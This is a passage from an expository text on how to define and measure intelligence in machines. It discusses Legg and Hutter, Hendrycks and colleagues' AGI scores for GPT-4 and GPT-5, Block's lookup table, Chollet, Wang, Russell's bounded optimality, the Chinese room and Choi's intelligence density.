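Psychologists have also included knowledge in intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's summary, Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is a general, flexible and largely innate ability to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person builds up over time. An adolescent may have about as much fluid intelligence as an adult but usually has less crystallised intelligence. Modern intelligence tests often measure both. The Stanford-Binet test has separate sections on knowledge and fluid reasoning, while Raven's matrices, in which people complete patterns of shapes, depend on knowledge as little as possible.

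Legg and Hutter think that Cattell identified two different meanings of "intelligence". They argue that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long each has to deal with the task. Solving a difficult problem immediately depends mostly on experience. Solving it eventually may take very little intelligence, since an agent with unlimited time could try one possibility after another. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

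A vocabulary test can still provide evidence of that ability in people. If two adults had similar schooling and one knows far more words, that person probably learned faster or remembered better. Legg and Hutter warn that this inference fails for someone who had little access to education. They describe dynamic tests for such cases. An examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and observes how well the person improves. These tests take longer than ordinary ones and give the examiner more opportunity to influence the result.

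Stored knowledge is much weaker evidence of intelligence in machines than in people, since anyone can copy an encyclopedia onto a computer in minutes. Wang makes a similar argument about IQ tests in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. People are born with fairly similar problem-solving abilities, Wang argues, so those who solve more problems must have learned better. But engineers can design or train a computer to do well on an IQ test even if it can do and learn nothing else.

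### Knowledge as a tenth of the score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless applies this human approach to machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that grew out of Cattell's work and a century of statistical studies of test results. The list has ten components, each worth 10 points, and an AI with all 100 points would count as AGI.

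They applied it to two models from the company OpenAI, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
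| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues think models benefit most from vast training data in general knowledge, literacy and mathematics. GPT-4 earned 18 of its 27 points in these three components and GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57, so most of the improvement came from the other seven. The general knowledge component gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Its sample questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete and what the aims of the Congress of Vienna were. In mathematics, GPT-4 got full marks only for arithmetic and no marks for geometry or calculus, while GPT-5 got full marks in every branch.

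The scores also show that a machine can have a profile that would be very unusual in a person. GPT-5 has nearly full marks for knowledge and none for long-term storage, which is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. It acquired its knowledge in training and, by this assessment, could not add to it afterwards. A high score for knowledge is therefore poor evidence of a machine's ability to learn.

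Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gives knowledge much more weight than the goal-based definition does. Planning, which they describe as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, is worth 1 point, half as much as history. Legg and Hutter deliberately avoid listing abilities. They regard intelligence as the effect of abilities like reasoning and learning, and allow that a machine might produce the same effect with abilities that people don't have.

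The two approaches also disagree about tools. If a chatbot is unsure of a date, searches for it and answers correctly, an observer who judges by success is satisfied. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. The weakness here is unreliable recall, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for avoiding invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that searching a database can't replace a lasting memory of private conversations and changing circumstances. They are probably right, but an observer could find the same weakness without listing memory as a separate ability, by giving the chatbot tasks that depend on what the user told it last week.

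Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a severely limiting kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. Under equal weights, a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage gets the same 9 points as one with 90% for knowledge and nothing for speed. Reynolds argues that these failures are not equivalent, because a system that cannot retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence.

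### Block's lookup table

GPT-5 still combines its knowledge in new ways, unlike a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and types the next line. Its answers are all sensible because people approved each one in advance. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

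The same trick works for any agent, since a policy is already a table with one row for every percept sequence. Suppose the agent can receive ten different percepts at each step. The table needs 10 rows for the first step, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. To cover 100 steps, it needs

10 + 10² + 10³ + … + 10¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰⁰ rows.

The rows do not have to list the agent's earlier actions, because the table itself determines them.

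Suppose the builders fill in each row with what a highly intelligent agent would do after those percepts. For 100 steps, the table and the agent behave identically in every environment. The table even appears to learn. If a tester teaches both a new word at step 3 and asks them to use it at step 60, the table has a row for that exact history, and the row contains the correct use of the word.

Anyone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour must therefore give the two the same score. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up how well a policy does, and the two policies are identical until the table runs out of entries. Requiring an accurate picture of the world doesn't necessarily exclude the table either. Richens and colleagues' procedure for recovering a world model uses only an agent's choices, so within its range it would recover the same model from the table.

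One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom stored one row, the builders would need 10²⁰ universes. A table of conversations would run out of atoms after a judge had typed three or four sentences. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter of ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information. On that estimate, there are about 2²⁶⁶, or 10⁸⁰, sensible messages of 266 letters.

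This makes behaviour very good evidence of intelligence. An observer who has a long conversation with a machine can be sure that it isn't working from a complete table. But Block's example is about what "intelligent" means, and even an impossible machine can show that good behaviour and intelligence are different things. How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Carnap allowed a scientific concept to differ from ordinary use if it was more fruitful, and misjudging an impossible machine matters little to a scientist who measures real ones.

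Smaller tables do exist. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each position in a table of a few thousand. Chess players use tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. No human player can do better than these tables in the positions they cover.

The weakness of seven-piece tables is their narrow range. They have no entry for the opening position of a chess game, let alone for a game of cards. Legg and Hutter's definition gives them very little intelligence, because they achieve almost nothing across a wide range of environments. The large table is harder to dismiss this way. A longer test would reveal the difference, because the table stops working at step 101, when the agent it copied would carry on. But a bigger table could cover the longer test, and since people live for a limited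 time, some finite table would cover everything a person could do in a lifetime. To tell the table from the agent, the observer would have to know what each would do if the test continued indefinitely, which no finite test can show.

The two replies work well together in practice, because any lookup table small enough to build covers too few situations to do well in a wide range of environments. The goal-based definition therefore gives the right answer about every pure lookup table that anyone will ever test.

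Block himself concluded instead that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so the definition needs a condition on the system's inner workings. Requiring a machine to process information as people do would be too strict, but the definition could require its program to be much smaller than the table it could replace. This excludes Block's machine, but it doesn't guarantee much intelligence. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner meets the condition with one short rule, because it has four possible percepts and a table for 1,000 steps would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ rows.

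Yudkowsky's requirement of efficiency has a similar effect, because the table uses an enormous amount of memory for each success. But Legg and Hutter, in a passage Wang quotes, call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge something's intelligence relative to the resources it uses.

A condition on inner workings also makes intelligence harder to judge, because observers could no longer rely on behaviour alone and would have to decide which mechanisms qualify. Block said that any intelligence in the machine's answers belonged to its programmers. That can't be the whole reason for excluding the machine, since people also owe much of what they know to parents, teachers and evolution. More importantly, people can apply what they were taught to cases their teachers never considered, whereas Block's machine is useless unless its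 programmers considered every case.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Partial versions of Block's machine are a more practical problem. A developer can't store every answer, but can often supply enough knowledge or practice to make a system excellent at one task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence designed to address this problem.

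Chollet notes that skill at chess is evidence of a person's general ability. Nobody is born knowing how to play, and people have only a few years to learn, so a strong player must be good at learning or reasoning. Developers of AI systems, however, can build in knowledge of the game or supply almost unlimited practice. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It became highly skilled, but that skill alone is little evidence of how it would cope with a different game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalise.

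He expresses this in a formula. Without its weights and averages, the score for learning a task to a given level of skill is roughly

generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience).

Each quantity is a share of the information needed to solve the task. The difficulty is the share that neither the built-in knowledge nor the training supplies. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a game, and each starts with 10% of the solution built in. The first gets 30% from training and works out the remaining 60%, so it scores 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The second gets 70% from training and works out the remaining 20%, so it scores 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Block's machine has 100% built in and nothing left to work out, so it scores 0.

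Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, similarly distinguishes intelligence from competence. Thomas defines intelligence as efficiency in creating explanatory knowledge, which accounts for observations by unseen mechanisms and can be used to work out what would happen if something were changed. Competence is the ability to use such knowledge to solve problems. A pocket calculator, for example, holds knowledge but never learns from its errors. Thomas thinks that many modern AI systems have high competence but low intelligence, because they learn mainly in training and the errors they make in use usually don't change them permanently. On this view, natural selection is not intelligent, because the knowledge it has stored in DNA is not explanatory.

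Chollet's proposal amends the goal-based definition. It still treats skill as success at a task, but gives the system less credit the more help it received. This fits Legg and Hutter's version fairly well, since they also want an agent to learn quickly in unfamiliar environments. It fits Russell's less well, because he judges an agent by whether its actions can be expected to achieve its objective, and an agent that acts on built-in knowledge may meet that standard very well.

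The amended score is also less useful for some purposes. Suppose that one program reaches the level of a good amateur after ten games, while another needs ten million games but then beats everyone. Chollet's measure may favour the first, which would suit someone who needs a partner for a new game by the evening, but someone who wants to win a championship next year should choose the second. How dangerous a machine is also depends more on what it can do than on how much training it needed.

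Prior knowledge is also hard to measure. Humans start with a good deal of knowledge from evolution, such as an understanding of objects and small numbers, but nobody knows exactly how much. Chollet proposes comparing systems that start with similar knowledge. He designed a set of puzzles, called ARC, that require only this basic human knowledge and give a few examples of each new rule, so that stored answers help as little as possible.

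### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang goes further and makes a lack of knowledge part of the definition. In wording from 1995, Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure.

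An intelligent system must therefore work under three conditions. It is finite, with a roughly constant speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning nobody restricts what it may be told or asked to do, even if a new fact contradicts what it believes or a new task is beyond its skills. Together, these conditions are stricter than having limited resources. A machine with a small memory could still have enough for the problems it accepts and refuse the rest. Wang does not allow it to refuse any.

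Adapting means using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited time among competing tasks. Wang counts a system as adaptive if it attempts this, whether or not it succeeds. If a courier has found the bridge open every weekday for a year, planning to use it tomorrow is adaptive, even if the bridge collapses overnight. The opposite of intelligence is then a fixed ability, which in animals people usually call instinct. A system with a fixed ability may perform better than an intelligent one, and in an environment that hardly changes it is usually simpler and faster. Neither does well in a completely unpredictable environment. Intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes, but slowly enough for experience to be useful.

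Block's machine has no intelligence by this definition, because its builders gave it sufficient knowledge for every situation it will meet. Its behaviour looks adaptive, but its stored answers never change. An observer could not tell this from outside, so Wang's definition depends on how a system works as well as on what it achieves.

Wang's definition replaces the goal-based one and makes success neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, because a system can adapt sensibly and fail, and a fixed program can succeed every time. Wang says that Legg and Hutter are defining something different, not that they are wrong. He has also designed a reasoning system, NARS, according to his definition. It starts with very few skills and acquires nearly all its skills from experience. Wang advises against using it for any job that an engineer already knows how to program efficiently.

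## Separating intelligence from calculation

Arithmetic is a kind of calculation, which means carrying out a fixed procedure on given inputs, and engineers already know how to program it efficiently. People might well call a child intelligent if she could multiply four-digit numbers in her head, but few would say the same of a pocket calculator, which multiplies faster and more reliably than any person.

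### Why arithmetic no longer counts

Intelligence tests have included numbers from the start. In Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first in the modern style, children counted coins and remembered digits, and the Wechsler test still includes basic arithmetic. Legg and Hutter write that people once regarded memory and number tasks as "defining hallmarks of human intelligence". These tasks are trivial for machines, so Legg and Hutter think the tasks do not test a machine's intelligence in any meaningful sense.

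As with chess, a person's skill at these tasks is still evidence of their ability to learn, but a calculator's correct answers are evidence only of its designers' ability, because they built the procedure into it.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) explains why computers are so good at arithmetic. He recalls that the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks. But when researchers programmed them to reason, they only matched beginners at very narrow tasks, and when they controlled a robot's camera and arm, they took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. Engineers design arithmetic circuits to use as few switching operations as possible, while people do sums with tens of billions of neurons that evolved for seeing and moving, and manage about one digit a second. Moravec imagines a surgeon rewiring a brain into 10 billion arithmetic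 circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, for a total of a trillion a second, about a million times as many as an early computer.

In vision, by contrast, people have the advantage over computers. The retina checks a million regions of the image for edges and movement about ten times a second. A robot's computer needs a few hundred instructions for each check, so matching the retina alone takes over a billion instructions a second. Seeing feels easy because people are extremely good at it. Moravec had described the general pattern in 1988, writing that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement but perhaps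 less than 100,000 for abstract thought.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, saying that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find these tasks less interesting. If they leave them out, the remaining tasks will suggest that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, also improved dramatically around 2012.

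Arithmetic alone shows that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how much intelligence a machine needs to do it, though Narayanan may be right that the paradox can't predict what machines will do next.

Some AI researchers suspect that critics keep changing the standard for intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, complained that whenever a program did something that had seemed to require intelligence, critics said it wasn't real thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Legg and Hutter expect the everyday concept of intelligence to keep changing as technology advances, which is one reason they want a definition based on principles that are unlikely to change.

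The complaint that critics keep changing the test for intelligence is fair if someone names a task as proof of intelligence and withdraws it as soon as a machine succeeds. But critics may also change the test because they have learned something, as they did when programs appeared that played chess well and could do nothing else. The goal-based definition avoids this problem because it doesn't name any particular task. Under this definition, arithmetic alone never counted as intelligence, and any intelligence a chess program has shown still counts, however many other programs later do the same.

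### Calculators and chess engines

Russell and Norvig's textbook uses a pocket calculator as an example of something it is pointless to call an agent. An observer could say that the calculator perceives "2 + 2 =" and chooses to display "4", but this hardly helps anyone understand it. If a nurse working out a dose types 50 instead of 5.0, the calculator multiplies by 50 just as reliably. It has no information about the patient and doesn't compare alternatives. A wrong dose would defeat the nurse's objective, but the calculator is only a tool for pursuing it and has no objective of its own.

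An observer could still insist that the calculator's objective is to display the right answer. The calculator would then succeed nearly every time, as a thermostat does, but at an extremely narrow task.

A chess engine also does nothing but calculate. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes how a typical game-playing program works. The program explores a tree of possible moves and replies. It can't follow every branch to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates how good each position is, for example by counting the pieces and checking the king's safety. It then works backwards from these estimates to pick the most promising move, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program.

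Suppose the program estimates its chances of winning. After move A, the opponent has two replies, which leave the program with chances of 0.6 and 0.7. The opponent will choose the first, so A is worth 0.6. The program then looks at move B and finds a reply that leaves it with only 0.4. It can ignore all the other replies to B, because B can't be worth more than 0.4. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. If each player always has 35 legal moves, there are 35⁶ (about 1.8 billion) possible sequences of six moves. A program that used the shortcut and always happened to look at the best moves first would have to evaluate only about 86,000 of the resulting positions.

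Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used custom chips to examine about 200 million chess positions a second. Stockfish runs a broadly similar search on ordinary computers but evaluates positions with a small neural network, and it is much stronger than Deep Blue was.

Each step in a chess engine's search is as mechanical as a step in long multiplication. But the engine represents the board accurately, updates that representation after every move, and compares its options by how likely they are to lead to a win. When the opponent makes an unexpected move, it chooses a different way to win. The definition therefore counts Deep Blue and Stockfish as intelligent within chess, although chess is only one of the many environments a general score would include. The definition excludes calculation that serves no objective of the system doing it.

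Some people would still object that Deep Blue won by brute force. Legg and Hutter themselves say that chess can be largely reduced to brute-force search. Russell notes that a program can examine billions of lines of play, while a human player seems to consider a few dozen at most. A definition based only on success does not account for this difference. A definition that rewards efficiency, like Yudkowsky's, gives the human more credit for each position examined.

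### Whether more computation wins

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in defence of brute force. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helped at first, but general methods that could exploit more computation eventually did much better. The winning method was massive search in chess, search combined with learning from self-play in Go, and learning from large amounts of data in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, because both keep improving as computers get faster.

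Similarly, Moravec (1998) had earlier observed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware.

If Sutton is right, calculation is the main ingredient of machine intelligence, and it would be a mistake to treat the two as opposites. But his argument is about methods that can use extra computation to get better results. A pocket calculator that ran a million times faster would only give the same answers sooner. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people still contribute a lot of ingenuity. For example, they design the structure that lets an image-recognition network recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture.

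Speed alone is not enough to play chess well. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a program searching every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. No foreseeable improvement in hardware would make up for that.

### The best program for a finite machine

Russell therefore thinks that perfect rationality, meaning always taking the action with the highest expected utility, is useless as a target for AI. Nobody can achieve it even in chess, where the board is tiny and fully visible and the rules are known. The rest of the world is vastly bigger, its rules are largely unknown, and an agent can see only part of it at a time.

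Russell and Subramanian call a program calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started calculating. In a chess tournament, a program that searches exhaustively meets this standard but loses every game because its clock runs out before it finishes calculating.

One solution is for the program to choose its calculations as carefully as its moves. The statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating, and suggested a way to do this in chess. But choosing the best calculations also takes calculation, and Russell and Subramanian note that this choice is often harder than the original problem.

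Their own answer is bounded optimality, which applies to the program as a whole instead of its individual actions or calculations. A machine M with finite memory can run only a finite set of programs, L. Let V(*l*, M, E) be the average utility that program *l* achieves when it runs on M in a given range of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is then

*l*\* = the program *l* in L for which V(*l*, M, E) is highest.

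Since the set is finite, at least one program must have the highest value, so this standard can always be met. But that program is hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Most of them can't play legal chess. At least one would do best under tournament conditions, but Russell and Subramanian admit that they don't know which.

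They did find bounded-optimal programs for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail. A machine reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or it will jam. Suppose it has three ways of reading addresses, with numbers taken from one of their examples:

| Reading time | Average reward if finished in time |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 |
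| 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the best program uses the slowest method. If it always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second method. If it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest method finishes before it arrives in only 30% of cases and earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second method finishes in half of cases and earns 0.25 on average, so the best program uses it even though the machine could run a more accurate method.

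Under this standard, an observer has to judge a program over many decisions. A single misread address doesn't show that the sorter has a bad program, because every program that is fast enough may make some mistakes. Russell says that many researchers now explain human errors in the same way, as what one would expect from a program well designed for the brain's limits. But he adds that such explanations work "if you make enough assumptions", and an observer free to assume anything about the brain could excuse almost any error.

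Bounded optimality also depends on the machine, so, like rationality, it doesn't measure how much an agent achieves. The best possible program for a thermostat's chip does very little, while a mediocre program on a supercomputer may do a great deal.

### Choosing what to calculate

Russell asks how a chess player knows what is worth thinking about. A player considering a good move doesn't spend long working out how to win after a stupid reply, because the opponent probably won't make one. Russell calls this way of choosing calculations rational metareasoning. It treats each calculation as an action that takes time and may lead to a better decision.

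A calculation helps only by improving the choice of action. Its value, if the agent will act immediately afterwards, is

(expected value of the action chosen after the calculation) − (value of the action the agent would choose now) − (cost of the calculation).

Suppose a chess program estimates that move A is worth 0.60 and move B is worth 0.55. It can check B more deeply at a cost of 0.02, perhaps because the check uses up time on the clock. The check will show that B is really worth either 0.75 or 0.35, with equal probability. In the first case the program will switch to B, and in the second it will play A. The expected value of its choice is then

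0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.675.

This is 0.075 better than playing A immediately, so after subtracting the cost the program gains 0.055. It should do the check.

Now suppose the check could only show that B is worth 0.58 or 0.52. The program would play A either way, so it would gain nothing from the check and lose 0.02. The same was true of the courier's traffic camera when the bridge was the better route whatever the camera showed.

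However, a calculation that can't change the decision by itself may make another one possible. Suppose that after this second kind of check, the program can look further ahead for another 0.02, and that this will raise or lower its estimate of B by 0.20 with equal probability. B could then turn out to be worth 0.78, 0.72, 0.38 or 0.32. In the first two cases the program would switch to B, so the average value of its choice would be

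(0.78 + 0.72 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.675.

Subtracting 0.04 for the two checks from their combined gain of 0.075 leaves a net gain of 0.035. A program that considered only one check at a time would never start. Hay and colleagues prove that a program using this one-step rule never calculates when it would be best to stop, but it often stops too early. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives the full definition, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing its calculations optimally. That value is generally too hard to compute exactly, so real programs approximate it.

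Hay and colleagues show that an agent should, on average, put no more computation into a decision than the decision is worth, but that in a particular case it may be right to put in more. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option with little computation. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the second option is better, and each failure halves them. If successes and failures keep cancelling out, the odds keep returning to their starting value, where one more simulation is still worth running. The number of simulations therefore has no upper limit, although very long runs are extremely unlikely.

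These ideas also improve programs that play Go. Many of these programs estimate a move's value by simulating random games that start with it. A popular rule for choosing the next simulation comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every attempt on a bad machine loses money. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so programs that follow this rule spend too little time on moves that look bad at first. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop simulating and play. Hay and colleagues' own rules for choosing simulations performed better in Go.

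*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applied the same comparison of benefits and costs to AI agents that operate computer programs through a screen. These agents have to decide when to reason, use a tool, gather evidence or check a result. The difference between calculating and acting is less clear for them because a tool may both return information and change something on the screen.

Choosing what to calculate is part of acting intelligently. A calculator doesn't make this choice, because its user has already made it.

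### The Chinese room

Searle, who rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs, argued in 1980 that no calculation could amount to understanding, whatever it achieved. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, without knowing what any of the symbols mean. Searle thought a computer was in the same position, since it also manipulates symbols according to their form.

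The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

If intelligence is defined as successful action, calling the room intelligent means only that it is competent, whether or not it understands Chinese. An observer would first identify the agent. If the agent is the whole room, the questions are its percepts, the answers are its actions, and its objective is to reply sensibly. The room succeeds, so it is good at conversing in Chinese. The man's own objective is to follow the rulebook, and he succeeds at that too. Searle could accept both judgements, because his story assumes that the answers are excellent.

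Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. If the Chinese room performs just as well without understanding, the lack of it has no practical consequences. If understanding does make a difference in some situations, a test that covers those situations will partly measure it. Russell and Subramanian likewise start from an agent's behaviour and leave open whether the agent has any thoughts.

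This reply leaves understanding out of intelligence, although many people count it as part. The omission seems acceptable for someone who wants to know whether a machine can translate a contract or win at chess, but finding out whether the machine has a mind will require other evidence.

### Measuring capacity without goals

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) answers Searle by asking what the rulebook must contain. People outside the room could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book can't list all the answers. It must contain a general method, such as long multiplication, that gives correct answers to questions its author never considered. Choi concludes that the intelligence is in the rulebook.

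This argument depends on the questions being unlimited. In a conversation of limited length, a judge can ask only finitely many questions, and an enormous list like Block's could in principle cover them. But any rulebook that people could actually build would need general methods.

Choi turns this difference between listing answers and working them out into a measure. A system's intelligence density is

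I = log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of a complete description of the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to give a shorter description of the other. The formula doesn't mention goals or rewards. Choi says that it measures the capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without anyone having to specify the goals.

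A multiplication table for single digits has 100 answers. At about 7 bits each, it takes 700 bits to store, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 answers and, with the same storage for each, a density of about 0.0002. (Choi gives 0.00005, which does not follow from these figures.) Long multiplication needs only the small table and about 100 bits of rules, or 800 bits in total. Its density for two numbers of *n* digits is about 6.6*n* / 800, which is 0.017 for two-digit numbers, 0.83 for hundred-digit numbers, and keeps growing as *n* increases.

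Choi considers this growth more important than the density at any one size. A system "knows" a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit.

| System | What happens to its density as the problems get larger | Choi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Stays near zero | Does not compute |
| Lookup table | Falls towards zero | Memorises |
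| Adder circuits | Stays about the same | Compute without knowing |
| Multiplication method | Grows without limit | Knows |
| Chess engine | Grows without limit | Knows |
| Human brain | Grows without limit | Knows |

The adder circuits are rated lower because adding longer numbers requires more circuitry. A general method therefore counts as knowing addition and a circuit does not, even if they give identical answers to every sum the circuit can handle. The chess engine's rating in the table assumes larger and larger boards. Stockfish is designed for a 64-square board, so the rating applies to an idealised engine that could play on a board of any size.

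Choi's measure puts long multiplication in the same category as the human brain. The goal-based definition separates them, because long multiplication pursues no objective and has no picture of its surroundings. Within arithmetic, long multiplication has a far higher density than the brain because its description is so short. Choi accepts this and treats the brain's low density in any single subject as a trade-off for covering many subjects. He also describes his measure as complementary to Legg and Hutter's, which concerns an agent's ability to find or adapt procedures for many environments, while his concerns what a fixed procedure can do in one subject.

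Choi's reply to Searle has a similar limit. He argues that in subjects where people can specify which answers are correct, the right arrangement of symbols is enough to produce them, and that meaning within such a subject consists of this arrangement. Searle had already granted that the room's answers were correct, but denied that producing them was enough for meaning. Choi acknowledges that he is offering a competing account, not refuting Searle on Searle's own terms.

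A measure of intelligence also probably can't do without goals entirely. A program that multiplied correctly and then added 1 to every answer would have almost the same density as one that multiplied correctly. Choi accepts that a system can score highly and be wrong, and calls such a system "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". He also concedes that a source of truly random numbers technically passes his test for knowing, since its outputs are unlimited and independent. To exclude it, he asks whether the outputs are correct for a particular subject. But someone has to decide what counts as correct, which is very close to choosing an objective.

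## Combining performance in many environments into one score

Choosing an objective lets an observer score a system on one task, but that score may reveal little about how the system would do on others. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argue that specific tasks like chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which many people saw as milestones for AI, are the wrong way to measure a machine's intelligence.

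Adding more tasks doesn't always improve a test much. An ordinary IQ test contains several kinds of puzzle, but in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote some simple programs that scored about as well as people on such tests, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011). An observer who adds more tasks must also decide how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter regard this as a fundamental problem for any intelligence test, since different cultures value different abilities. Their measure includes every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight.

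### Actions, observations and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action, and its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

With a reward signal, a tester can set an agent almost any task by choosing what to reward, even if the agent can't understand instructions. The tester could instead build a goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one goal.

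Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. In each round, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The guess is the action, and how the coins land is the observation. The agent keeps both coins if it guesses right, so the reward is $1 or nothing. With fair coins, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads are ¼, ½ and ¼, so always guessing one head wins half the rounds, and no policy does better.

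The coins may be biased, however. If each lands heads with probability *p*, the chance of two heads is *p*² and the chance of exactly one is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so guessing two heads is better when *p* is above ⅔. An intelligent agent would notice after several rounds that heads kept coming up, and change its guess.

The value V of an agent in an environment is its expected total reward there. In an endless game this total could be infinite, so researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor such as 0.95 for each step of delay. A reward of 0.7 then counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. An agent that discounts at this rate hardly plans more than 20 steps ahead, which is too few for some tasks. Legg and Hutter also did not want their definition to depend on someone's choice of discount factor.

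The measure includes only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1. The Two Coins Game qualifies if a correct guess pays ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head has a value of ½, and always guessing two has a value of ¼.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

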